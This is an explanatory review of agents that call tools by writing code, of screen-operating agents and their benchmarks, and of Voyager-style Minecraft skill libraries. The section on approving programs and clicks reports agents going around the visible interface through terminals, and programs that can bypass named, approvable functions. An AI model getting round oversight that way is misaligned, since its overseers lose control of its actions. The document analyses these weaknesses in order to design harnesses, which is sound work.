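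Developers have reported token savings of about 98–99%, but Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, note that these reports include no benchmark. A suitable example can easily produce such a figure. In the invoice task, the program reads 97% fewer tokens than even the four-run method. The savings would be far smaller for a task that needs two small calls.

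Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, ran an independent test and fixed the main analysis in advance. Three open-weight models worked on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools:

| Model | Success with plain MCP (%) | Success with code mode (%) | Code mode without return hints (%) | Reduction in tokens with code mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 84 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 | 70 |
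| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 | 90 |

The return hints describe what each function returns. The model has to write its program before it sees an invoice, so without the hints it may not know whether the amount is under `amount` or `total_due`. Gemma and Nemotron did much worse without the hints than with plain MCP. Rai wrote the hints by hand, so a company with thousands of poorly documented tools may not get the same results. The 119 tasks also came from only 21 templates, and Gemma's small gain in success could be due to chance. But the token savings are large for all three models, and they are more convincing than the developers' figures because Rai measured them over a whole set of tasks.

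Commercial models can also call tools by writing code, according to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 questions from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Eleven did at least as well with Python as with JSON. With Python, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, while GPT-4o's fell from 81.9% to 55.0% because it wrote line-break codes as literal text and its programs failed to run. In a separate test with many simultaneous calls, Claude Sonnet 5 began to omit JSON calls at around 70, but made all 100 with a program.

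Their functions only recorded the arguments and didn't contact a real service. When one call depended on another, the model had to work out the intermediate value itself. The results therefore show that newer models can write correct calls in Python, but not that they can write programs that handle unfamiliar data.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared agents that write programs with agents that make separate tool calls, using working MCP servers. The agents that wrote programs took far fewer turns and usually did the tasks about as well. They did worse on some tasks involving three servers, often because the model had left out a case that a step-by-step agent could have handled when it arose. Step-by-step agents also sometimes did better in open-ended work, such as summarising material from Wikipedia or Reddit, where each result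 affects what to look for next.

The savings shrink when the alternative can already run programs. Yang and colleagues took two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and replaced all their tools with one that executes code. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points. Compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools, the average cost changed as follows:

| Agent | Computation tasks | Changes to existing software |
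|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24.6% lower | 14.4% higher (not significant) |
| Codex | 6.7% lower (not significant) | 19.9% lower |

Both agents normally have a shell tool, which can already combine many operations. Claude Code also has a dedicated file-editing tool. Without it, the model had to write a Python script for every edit.

### Operating a screen

An agent that writes programs still needs functions to call, and much software offers none. An agent that controls a screen gets a screenshot as input and writes an action such as `{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [412, 318]}`. The harness performs the click, waits briefly for the screen to change and sends a new screenshot. Other actions type text, press keys, scroll or drag. Some game-playing agents also take pixels as input.

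If the 200 invoices were in an old accounting program without an API, the agent might click the "Amount" heading to sort them, read the top three rows and type the total into an email. This could take about a dozen steps instead of 202 separate calls, because the program does the sorting. If the column weren't sortable, the agent would have to scroll through the whole list and keep track of the largest amounts.

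Screen control has its own sources of error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents (2026)* cites work on smartphone agents in which a model identified the right element but missed it because of a small error in position. The screen may also change between the screenshot and the click. In one test on a booking site, a pop-up kept moving while the model decided what to do, so the click landed where the close button had been.

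That test is part of *OSWorld 2.0 (2026)*, a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using a tutorial, receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email changes the requirements while it works. After each task, a program checks the final state against a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average.

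The best model in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. When it could perform several actions between screenshots, it took an average of 103 turns and cost about $72 per task. With one action per turn, it needed about 190 turns and completed 18.5%. The same model scored 83.5% on the shorter tasks in a revised version of the original OSWorld, so success on short tasks does not reliably predict success on long ones.

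Agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. These failures were a bigger problem than clicking. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This doesn't mean that the share of completed tasks had more than tripled since June:

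| | June result | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Fully completed tasks | 20.6% | Not given |
| Partial score | 54.8% | 72.6% |
| Tasks | All 108 | Those that work without internet access |
| Benchmark version | 24 June 2026 | 8 August 2026 |
| Tester | XLANG Lab | OpenAI |

The scoring rule makes the biggest difference. Full completion requires a perfect score on a task, while partial scoring gives credit for each checkpoint. If every checkpoint counts equally, an expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints scores 96% under partial scoring and 0% under full completion. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 43% on the tasks it did not fully complete, which raised its overall partial score to 54.8%. A model with a partial score of 72.6% could have fully completed anywhere from 0% to 72.6% of its tasks.

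Even the two partial scores, 54.8% and 72.6%, come from different tasks and versions. OpenAI's own table allows a more useful comparison, because it reports scores on the same subset. Astra scored 72.6%, 2.4 points more than Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain in speed is clearer than the gain in score.

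### Approving programs and clicks

With named calls, a harness can allow `get_invoice` automatically and ask the manager before every `send_email`. If the agent submits a program instead, the harness may show a single request to run it, even if the program makes 200 harmless reads and sends one email. *DADL (2026)*, a proposed language for describing company tools to agents, points out that permissions and approval prompts designed for individual tools no longer match what the agent submits. Inspecting the request requires analysing code, and the number of calls in a loop can depend on data that nobody has seen yet.

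This is a serious drawback, but developers can reduce it. The functions in the sandbox still have names, so the harness can check each call as the program makes it and pause before `send_email`. The agent could also use a program only to read the invoices, then send the email with an ordinary call. That adds one run of the model, but the manager can see the total before approving the message. Neither method is enough if the sandbox has open internet access or passwords, because the program can then bypass the named functions.

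Clicks are harder to control. A click at (412, 318) might send an email or close a window, depending on what is on the screen, so it is hard to predict the effects of actions from a list of permitted ones. Asking a person to approve each of 190 steps would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions. In its internal test of computer-use safety, the reviewer reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%. The result suggests that checking actions in context can help where a fixed list cannot, though outside evidence would be more convincing because OpenAI designed both the test and the reviewer.

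Watching the screen may not be enough either, because an agent on a full desktop can usually open a terminal. In OSWorld 2.0, terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions, nearly as many as clicks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by using a browser's programming functions to extract data that the page didn't display.

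## Voyager, the Minecraft agent that writes its own skills

The programs in the previous section are used once, so the model has to write new code each month to email the invoice total. Voyager, which NVIDIA and four universities released in May 2023, keeps the programs that work and calls them from later ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, present it as the first agent built on a language model that keeps acquiring skills in a game world without human help. They did not train a model for it. Voyager uses GPT-4, which stays unchanged during a run, and stores what it learns as a collection of JavaScript functions.

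### What Minecraft asks of a player

Minecraft has a large, randomly generated world made of blocks, with no storyline or set goal. In NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough* (2023), Jim Fan, one of Voyager's authors, gives this freedom as a reason for choosing the game, since an agent has to find its own objectives.

The game's rules still impose an order on what a player can do. A player breaks trees for logs, turns logs into planks and sticks, and uses these to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. Stone yields usable cobblestone only to a pickaxe, iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and diamonds require an iron one. Wang and colleagues list a short route to a diamond in ten tasks:

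1. Mine 3 logs.
2. Make a crafting table.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe.
4. Mine 11 cobblestone (3 for the next pickaxe and 8 for a furnace).
5. Make a stone pickaxe.
6. Make a furnace.
7. Mine 3 iron ore.
8. Smelt the ore into ingots.
9. Make an iron pickaxe.
10. Mine a diamond.

Minecraft's technology tree is a sequence of materials in which a player who skips a step can't complete the later ones. Researchers often measure an agent's progress by whether it reaches wooden, stone, iron and diamond tools.

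### What Voyager receives and controls

The harness describes the game to Voyager in text, without images. The description includes the bot's inventory, equipment, position, health and hunger, as well as the time of day, the type of landscape, and the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks of the bot.

It acts through Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling a Minecraft character from JavaScript. According to PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, the library's documentation, a bot can find any type of block in milliseconds, and an add-on plans its walking routes. Voyager's developers wrote a further layer of functions on top:

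| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `exploreUntil` | Walks in one direction until it finds something or time runs out |
| `mineBlock` | Finds blocks of a given type nearby, walks to them, digs them out and collects them |
| `craftItem` | Walks to a nearby crafting table and makes an item |
| `smeltItem` | Smelts an item in a nearby furnace |
| `killMob` | Attacks a creature and collects what it drops |

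Voyager can mine three pieces of iron ore with a single call, `mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 3)`, whereas a human player has to look for the ore, walk there without falling into lava, aim, and hold down a button. The function searches by block type and distance without checking whether the bot could see the block, so it can find ore buried in rock. The prompt limits searches to 32 blocks and adds "Do not cheat." The researchers also made the game more forgiving. A bot that dies comes back nearby with its inventory, whereas a player normally drops everything, and the bot gets its crafting table and furnace back after each program.

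These functions are Voyager's tools. A skill is a stored program that combines several of them, and later programs can call it as if it were one more tool.

### One cycle

In most of the agents described so far, the model determines which tool to call next and when to stop. Voyager's harness instead runs a fixed loop:

```python
completed, failed = [], []
library = SkillLibrary()
state = game.start()

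while iterations_remain():
    task = propose_task(state, completed, failed)
    code = feedback = errors = critique = None

    for attempt in range(4):
        skills = library.find_five(task, feedback)
        code = write_function(task, state, skills,
                              code, feedback, errors, critique)
        state, feedback, errors = game.run(code)
        success, critique = judge(task, state)
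        if success:
            break

    if success:
        library.add(code)
        completed.append(task)
    else:
        failed.append(task)
```

`propose_task`, `write_function` and `judge` are separate calls to GPT-4, each with its own prompt. To save tokens, every call starts from a fresh context, so GPT-4 has only the information that the harness passes to it.

The first call generates the bot's tasks one at a time, building a sequence that Wang and colleagues call an automatic curriculum. The prompt contains the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible and an instruction to propose one task that is new but not too hard, in a fixed format such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". For example, a bot that starts in a desert should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, writes and answers questions about the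 game to provide background, sometimes with the help of a Minecraft wiki. The harness adds some information to the prompt gradually, leaving out health, hunger and the time of day until the bot has completed 15 tasks.

Next, the harness looks for useful skills. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving the task. The harness combines this with any feedback from the game and searches the stored skills' descriptions by embedding similarity, as a host can do with tools. It then puts the five closest skills in the prompt. *VOYAGER* (Xie, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an iron pickaxe. The suggestion mentions three iron ingots and two sticks, and the search returns skills for smelting iron and for making sticks, a crafting table, a furnace and a wooden pickaxe. In a test of 309 retrievals, the top result was right 80.2% of the time, and the top five included the right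 skill 96.5% of the time.

GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function. Its prompt includes instructions to explain why the last attempt failed, if there was one, to plan before writing code, and to make the function reusable in later programs. The function should therefore check the inventory and collect whatever is missing.

The game returns two kinds of feedback. The functions write progress messages to the chat log, such as one saying that the bot needs seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. The JavaScript interpreter reports errors in the code.

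Finally, Voyager uses a separate GPT-4 call to check whether the bot has completed the task, a step Wang and colleagues call self-verification. The call takes the task and the resulting game state as input and outputs a verdict with a critique. If the task was to craft a wooden pickaxe and the inventory contains the materials but no pickaxe, the verdict is failure and the critique includes instructions for crafting one.

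When a task succeeds, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the function in up to six sentences, and the harness stores the function, indexed by the description's embedding vector. After four failed attempts, the harness records the task as failed and moves on, though the curriculum can propose the task again.

### The stone shovel

A stone shovel takes one piece of cobblestone and two sticks, and two planks make four sticks. In an example that Wang and colleagues print, the bot has neither sticks nor planks. When the program runs, the chat log reports that the bot needs two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 receives this log and revises the function. Its new version, slightly simplified and without the steps for cobblestone and the crafting table, is:

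```javascript
async function craftStoneShovelWithTable(bot) {
  if (sticksCount < 2) {
    if (planksCount < 2) {
      await mineBlock(bot, "acacia_log", 1);
      await craftItem(bot, "acacia_planks", 1);
    }
    await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
  }
  await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
}
```

The numbers in `craftItem` set how many times a recipe runs, and one run makes four planks from one log, or four sticks. Once the shovel is in the inventory, the judge can approve the task and the function enters the library. A later function that needs a shovel can then call this one in a single line, just as the paper's example function for mining cobblestone calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if the bot has no pickaxe.

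The missing planks produced a message in the chat log, while invalid code produces an error from the interpreter. For example, GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", but Minecraft has acacia planks and no acacia axe. The interpreter returned an error stating that no item had that name, and the next version of the code made a wooden axe.

### Items and tools

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three agents they adapted to Minecraft: ReAct, Reflexion (which adds written reflections on failures to ReAct) and AutoGPT (which splits a goal into subgoals). Each ran three times, for up to 160 rounds of writing or revising code, called iterations.

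Voyager found 63 distinct items on average, which Wang and colleagues report as 3.3 times as many as its best competitor, AutoGPT. The journal version of *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.1 times. In the preprint's item lists, Voyager's runs found 63, 58 and 67 items and AutoGPT's found 11, 22 and 25, a ratio of 3.2. The choice of figure hardly matters, because Voyager's worst run found more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best. ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five.

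This table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach each level of tool, with the standard deviation and the number of successful runs:

| Method | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) |
| Reflexion | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | None (0/3) |
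| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | None (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The abstract's claim that Voyager reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster comes from the first column, where 92 / 6 = 15.3. That column is for the wooden tool, the easiest milestone. Voyager's advantage falls to 94 / 11 = 8.5 times for stone and 135 / 21 = 6.4 times for iron. These ratios compare iterations, not minutes or money. Each Voyager iteration includes a call to the judge, which AutoGPT doesn't make, so Voyager's cost advantage is probably smaller.

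AutoGPT's figures are also puzzling. Its first run's list of items contains no tools, although the table lists wooden, stone and iron tools for all three runs. And three numbers that average 135 and don't exceed 160 can't have a standard deviation of 103, because the maximum is about 45. Both would make sense if the first run continued past 160 iterations and only then got its tools. In that case, AutoGPT's other two runs needed fewer than 60 iterations on average for a wooden tool, and Voyager was less than ten times as fast as those two. That would still be a large advantage, but the 15.3 figure would depend heavily on one slow run.

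Three runs are enough to establish the wide gap in items, but too few to show much about diamond tools. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of its three runs, and the version without a skill library did so in none. If both versions had a one-in-three chance per run, the version without the library would still fail in all three runs about 30% of the time.

The results also depend on the language model. Voyager did about equally well with a slightly later version of GPT-4. But in *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, changing the prompts as little as possible. Voyager then took 11, 19 and 25 iterations to make the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, and one of three runs failed to make an iron pickaxe within the 30-iteration limit. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the original prompts were tailored to GPT-4.

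### Were the comparisons fair?

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT were designed for text tasks, and each received only the instruction to explore the world and get as many items as possible. None had Voyager's curriculum or skill library. Xie notes in the slides that ReAct also had no error messages or judge, and that AutoGPT had no judge. Wang and colleagues reply that no language-model agent worked in Minecraft without modification at the time, so they adapted representative ones as best they could.

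That is a reasonable defence of the choice of competitors, but AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete whenever its code ran without an error, so a program that only logged a message about missing planks would count as having made a shovel. The 3.3-fold gap is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose agent loop does badly in Minecraft without a curriculum and a check on success, but weaker evidence that Voyager's versions of them are the best available.

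The competitors that the abstract calls the "prior SOTA" (state of the art) don't include the best Minecraft agents of the time. Several earlier systems played from screen pixels and produced low-level controls such as key presses and mouse movements. Wang and colleagues left them out because Mineflayer gives Voyager high-level commands, which would make the comparison unfair. They write that they wanted to test how far GPT-4 could go as a learning agent, not to solve vision or motor control. They add that the approaches could be combined if a pixel-based controller offered functions that code can call.

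I think it was right to give Voyager `mineBlock`, since an agent with that function has a much easier problem than one that must learn to aim at a block. But it means that Voyager's results don't show that writing code is a better way to play Minecraft than using the keyboard and mouse.

### Four new tasks in a new world

To test whether the skill library was useful beyond the world in which Voyager had built it, Wang and colleagues emptied the bot's inventory, generated a new world and set four tasks. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals, which replaced the automatic curriculum, and each agent had 50 iterations. The table gives the average number of iterations and the number of successes in three attempts:

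| Method | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct or Reflexion | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | None (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

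Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the abstract concludes that it can solve new tasks from scratch "while other techniques struggle to generalize". But the version without a library succeeded in 11 of 12 with no stored skills to transfer, so the ability to solve these tasks came mostly from GPT-4 and the feedback loop. The library mainly improved speed, reducing the number of iterations on all four tasks by between 22% (lava bucket) and 47% (diamond pickaxe).

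The tasks were new but not very different from what Voyager had already done. None of the four items appears in the lists from its exploration runs, but one of those runs had produced a diamond sword and a clock. A clock requires gold and redstone, and redstone is also used to make a compass. The test therefore shows that the skills work in a new place and in new combinations, but not how much they would help with very different tasks, such as farming or building.

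MineDojo, the project that published Voyager's code, warns that the subgoals Voyager generates for a task are occasionally illogical and suggests that users regenerate them if they notice a flaw.

### Which parts of Voyager matter

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. These are the main ones for Voyager:

| Change | Effect on distinct items found |
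|---|---|
| Random curriculum | 93% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | About 82% fewer (GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many) |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer |
| No skill library | Progress levels off in the later stages |
| Hand-written curriculum | Fewer than with the automatic one |

The curriculum has the largest effect, but it was compared with weak alternatives. The random version picked tasks in any order from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so a bot that had nothing could be assigned a diamond sword. The result shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, which is almost inevitable given Minecraft's technology tree. The hand-written version was the ten-step route to a diamond. Ten tasks aimed at a single item were unlikely to produce 63 different items, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 sets better tasks than a person who is trying to explore.

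A fairer alternative would be a long list of tasks written by an experienced player and ordered by difficulty. Wang and colleagues object that such a list takes expertise to write and can't change to suit the bot's circumstances. The second objection is stronger, because a fixed list might require sand when the nearest desert is far away.

The 73% drop without self-verification probably has two causes. With no judge to detect when a task was done, this version always spent four iterations on each task. It could therefore attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations, while Voyager could move on after a single successful attempt. It also abandoned tasks that the bot had not completed. Stopping once a task is done is a real benefit when iterations are limited, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the value of the judge's critiques. Reflexion had the same judge and still found only five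 items per run, which suggests that a judge is of little use without specific tasks to check.

The skill library's effect appears only late in a run. In the tool table, the version without a library reached wooden and stone tools about as quickly as Voyager, which makes sense because a program for a wooden pickaxe is short enough to write from scratch. It took 29 iterations to reach iron tools, compared with Voyager's 21, but with three runs and standard deviations of 11 and 7, this difference could be chance. Stored functions should help most with long tasks, where GPT-4 would otherwise have to write every step correctly in one program. That fits the way the version without a library plateaued late in the run.

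### How much GPT-4 already knew

Voyager's discoveries are new to the bot but not to the language model. Players have written about Minecraft online for more than a decade, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the curriculum draws on GPT-4's "internet-scale knowledge". They also write that the wiki was optional because even GPT-3.5 understood the game's mechanics well. The prompts also contain some information about the game, including a comment that iron ore is usually underground.

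An agent without this knowledge would have to learn by trial and error that three planks and two sticks make a pickaxe. Voyager only has to turn a known recipe into working code. That is still difficult, as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 shows. GPT-4 proposed the tasks and judged the results in both cases, so the difference came from writing code alone.

A better test of discovery would change the recipes, so that what GPT-4 remembers is wrong. Voyager's mistakes suggest what might happen. Its curriculum sometimes asked for a copper sword, which the game didn't have, and its programs tended to use cobblestone, which doesn't burn, as fuel. The loop can correct these mistakes, since an impossible task goes on the failed list after four attempts and bad code produces an error. But it would have to correct them much more often if many recipes were changed.

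For an unfamiliar domain, Wang and colleagues suggest supplying an external source of knowledge like the Minecraft wiki. This should work for a company's well-documented internal software, but it wouldn't help in an environment that nobody has described.

### What the judge can miss

Voyager adds a skill to its library when the judge approves it, so the judge's mistakes can have lasting effects. Wang and colleagues report that the judge sometimes rejected a success. For instance, it didn't recognise that string in the inventory meant the bot had beaten a spider. Such an error wastes iterations and loses a working program.

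The judge can also approve a failure. For mining tasks, it is instructed to check only the final inventory. If the bot is asked to mine three logs and already has four, the task can pass even if the new program did nothing. Any eating task counts as a success if the hunger bar is full, whether or not the bot has eaten.

Even a correct verdict covers only one run in one situation. Wang and colleagues print five skills from the library, and one of them, `craftWoodenPlanks`, has a bug. The function checks the inventory for a log and stores its type. If there is no log, it mines one but doesn't update the type, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined kind. The function therefore works only if the bot already has a log, which was presumably the case when the skill passed verification. The retry loop can hide this bug, because after the first failure the bot has a log and a second call succeeds.

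Voyager has no ordinary software tests, which would catch the bug by running the function with an empty inventory. A separate success check for each task would be more reliable, but the researchers would have to write each one by hand, and they can't anticipate which tasks the curriculum will generate. Voyager therefore uses a general judge so that the agent can set its own goals.

The judge also limits which goals the agent can set. Because the judge receives only text, the curriculum prompt rules out building, placing and planting, which are hard to verify by text alone. To work around this, Wang and colleagues had people either criticise the bot's work or divide it into smaller steps, and with their help it built a house and a portal. Smyth and Suglia later gave the judge screenshots instead. It approved 20 of 50 building attempts, 18 of which had actually succeeded.

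### Lifelong learning without changing the model

In machine learning, "learning" usually means adjusting a model's parameters, or weights. Voyager's developers could not adjust GPT-4's weights because they used the model through OpenAI's API. Instead, the text that GPT-4 receives changes during a run.

Let *θ* be GPT-4's weights and *L*ₜ the skill library after *t* tasks. For a task *g* in game state *s*, the harness retrieves five skills *R*(*g*, *L*ₜ), and GPT-4 writes a program:

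*p* = GPT-4_θ(*g*, *s*, *R*(*g*, *L*ₜ))

If the judge approves the result, Voyager adds the program *p* to its skill library, so *L*ₜ₊₁ = *L*ₜ ∪ {*p*}. Otherwise the library stays the same. The model's weights don't change in either case. The lists of completed and failed tasks also persist and influence what the curriculum proposes next. This notation leaves out the feedback between attempts, which the harness clears before each new task.

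"Lifelong learning" here therefore means that the agent accumulates programs it can use later, including in another world. GPT-4 itself doesn't get better at Minecraft, so without the library and task history it would be no more skilled after 160 iterations than before the first. Voyager also learns little from failure. If four attempts at a task fail, the harness keeps the task's name but not the code or the reason for the failure, so a later attempt may repeat the same mistakes.

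Adding a function to Voyager's library doesn't alter the functions already there, whereas training a neural network on new tasks can make it lose its ability to do old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A person can also read, correct or delete a skill, which is far harder with knowledge stored in weights. But a skill is only useful if the search finds it, and choosing the right five gets harder as similar functions accumulate. A run of 160 iterations is too short to show whether retrieval would stay as accurate after thousands of tasks.

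It seems reasonable to count saving files as learning if it improves later performance. Voyager did the four unseen tasks in fewer iterations with its library than without it, but the improvement was mainly in speed, which limits the claim.

Because the skills are ordinary code, other agents can use them too. AutoGPT succeeded in none of 12 attempts on its own and in four of 12 when Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library. They call the library a "plug-and-play asset", but that overstates its benefit, since AutoGPT still failed two-thirds of the time. Voyager without any library succeeded 11 times, so on these tasks its feedback loop and judge helped more than its stored skills.

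## Skill libraries since Voyager

Voyager's library held JavaScript functions for one game. Later projects changed who writes the skills, how the harness repairs and shares them, and what form they take. By 2026 coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could load skills for office work, science and finance from ordinary folders.

### What counts as a skill

A skill is a stored, reusable procedure for a kind of task, written as code, as instructions or as both. A skill library is a store from which an agent retrieves the skills that suit its present task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, define a skill formally as

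*S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*)

where *C* determines whether the skill suits the situation and the goal, *π* is the procedure, *T* determines when it has finished, and *R* is the interface (a name, arguments and a return value). In Voyager's stone shovel function, *π* is the body of the function, *T* is the point at which it returns, and *R* is its name and arguments. The stored description does the work of *C*, because the harness compares it with the task.

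Skills resemble tools, but a tool comes from outside and gives the agent something it lacks, while a skill combines things the agent can already do. If Voyager's shovel function were deleted, the agent would lose some time while GPT-4 rewrote it from `mineBlock` and `craftItem`. The travel assistant couldn't work out today's exchange rate if a developer deleted `get_exchange_rate`.

A memory records one event, such as where a bot found iron on its third day, while a skill is a way to find iron on any day. A model's weights can also hold a procedure, but not in a form that people can read. Jiang and colleagues' definition is wider on this point, since it allows *π* to be a trained neural network.

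Some cases are harder to classify. This function is code, and other programs can call it:

```javascript
async function getIron(bot) {
  await walkTo(bot, 112, 14, -38);
  await mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 3);
}
```

A function that mines ore at a fixed position works in only one world, and only until the ore there runs out, so it is a memory stored as code. It becomes a skill if it takes the position as an argument or searches for ore. A function can contain a fixed value and still be a skill if the value stays correct, as when it emails the finance department at the same address every month.

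A page of written advice is a skill if it explains when to use a method, lists its steps and describes a correct result, even though the model has to carry out the steps itself. "Be careful near lava" is not a skill because it contains no procedure. Jiang and colleagues also exclude plain prompt templates because they lack conditions for starting and stopping.

### Repairing and sharing skills in Minecraft

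Two of Voyager's successors use skills written by people rather than by the model. According to *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026), Odyssey has 183 handwritten JavaScript skills, and its language model only selects among them. By the deletion test, these skills are closer to tools, since the model can't replace a missing one. ADAM has 47 handwritten skills. It runs experiments to learn which items each skill needs and produces, then plans with the resulting map of causes and effects.

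Smyth and Suglia's VoyagerVision still has the model write the programs, but gives screenshots to the judge that decides whether they worked. The judge still approved a few failed buildings, so a library that relied on it could take in faulty programs.

Programmatic Skill Networks (PSN), from January 2026, keep a language model as the author but continue to revise skills after storing them. The harness records which skills call which others, and what each one needs and produces. It then does four things that Voyager doesn't:

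1. **Plan backwards.** It looks for a skill that produces the goal, then for skills that produce what that one needs. It asks the model for a new plan only if nothing fits.
2. **Trace failures.** If a pickaxe program fails because the smelting skill it calls ran out of fuel, the model reads a record of every skill that ran and edits the one at fault.
3. **Protect reliable skills.** The more dependable a skill has been, the less often the harness lets a failure change it.
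4. **Reorganise.** After a success, it looks for duplicates and shared steps to merge. It reverses a change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%.

For the third step, each skill has a value *V*, which is its success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty. The chance of an update is

*P*(update) = 0.9 · *σ*(5(0.6 − *V*)) + 0.1

where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). A skill with *V* = 0.2 has an 89% chance of an update, and one with *V* = 0.9 has a 26% chance. Since *V* cannot exceed 1, the chance never falls below about 21%, so even the best skills stay open to revision.

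Shi and colleagues ran Voyager's and ADAM's published code with the same two language models as PSN. The table gives the average number of iterations to each milestone and the number of successful runs:

| Agent | Language model | Iron tool | Diamond tool | Obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | GPT-5-mini | 34 (6/6) | 99 (2/6) | None (0/6) |
| ADAM | GPT-5-mini | 52 (3/3) | 74 (3/3) | None (0/3) |
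| PSN without repair | GPT-5-mini | 25 (3/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) |
| PSN | GPT-5-mini | 22 (6/6) | 35 (6/6) | 77 (1/6) |
| Voyager | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 60 (4/6) | 94 (1/6) | None (0/6) |
| ADAM | Qwen3-Coder-Next | None (0/3) | None (0/3) | None (0/3) |
| PSN | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 38 (6/6) | 49 (6/6) | None (0/6) |

PSN made a diamond tool in all 12 runs and Voyager in 3 of 12, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Results from the version of PSN without repair suggest that editing stored skills matters most, but that version had only three runs. Iteration counts probably understate how much computation PSN uses, because one repair can involve several skills (among repairs that involved more than one, the average was 2.7 with GPT-5-mini and 5.0 with Qwen).

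*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) lets agents learn from each other's skills. In its experiments, three agents play in separate copies of a Minecraft world. At dawn the game pauses, and each agent's model sorts the day's events into private memories, which include places and dates, and knowledge that would be useful elsewhere. New skills become available to the other agents at once, with their success and failure counts, but only the agent that wrote a skill can change or retire it. Every two days, another model call merges the agents' written lessons. It combines different wordings of the same lesson, notes which lessons several agents have confirmed, and resolves contradictions.

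Each version played ten runs of 30 game days, for a total of 30 agents:

| Agent | Deaths per agent | Made a diamond tool | Got obsidian | Entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, re-implemented | 228.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No stored knowledge | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE without sharing | 17.4 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenKAGE with unmerged lessons | 17.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

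(The Nether is a dangerous region that players reach through an obsidian portal.)

Voyager's very poor result comes from a version without the original's ready-made functions for gathering and smelting, because Yuan and colleagues gave every agent the same low-level commands. The benefit of sharing is also less certain than the comparison with Voyager suggests. Six agents got obsidian with sharing and two without, but the six came from only four of the ten groups, and all the runs used the same world. The agents did use the shared library, since between 62% and 65% of skill calls used another agent's skill, but this doesn't show how much worse they would have done with only their own skills.

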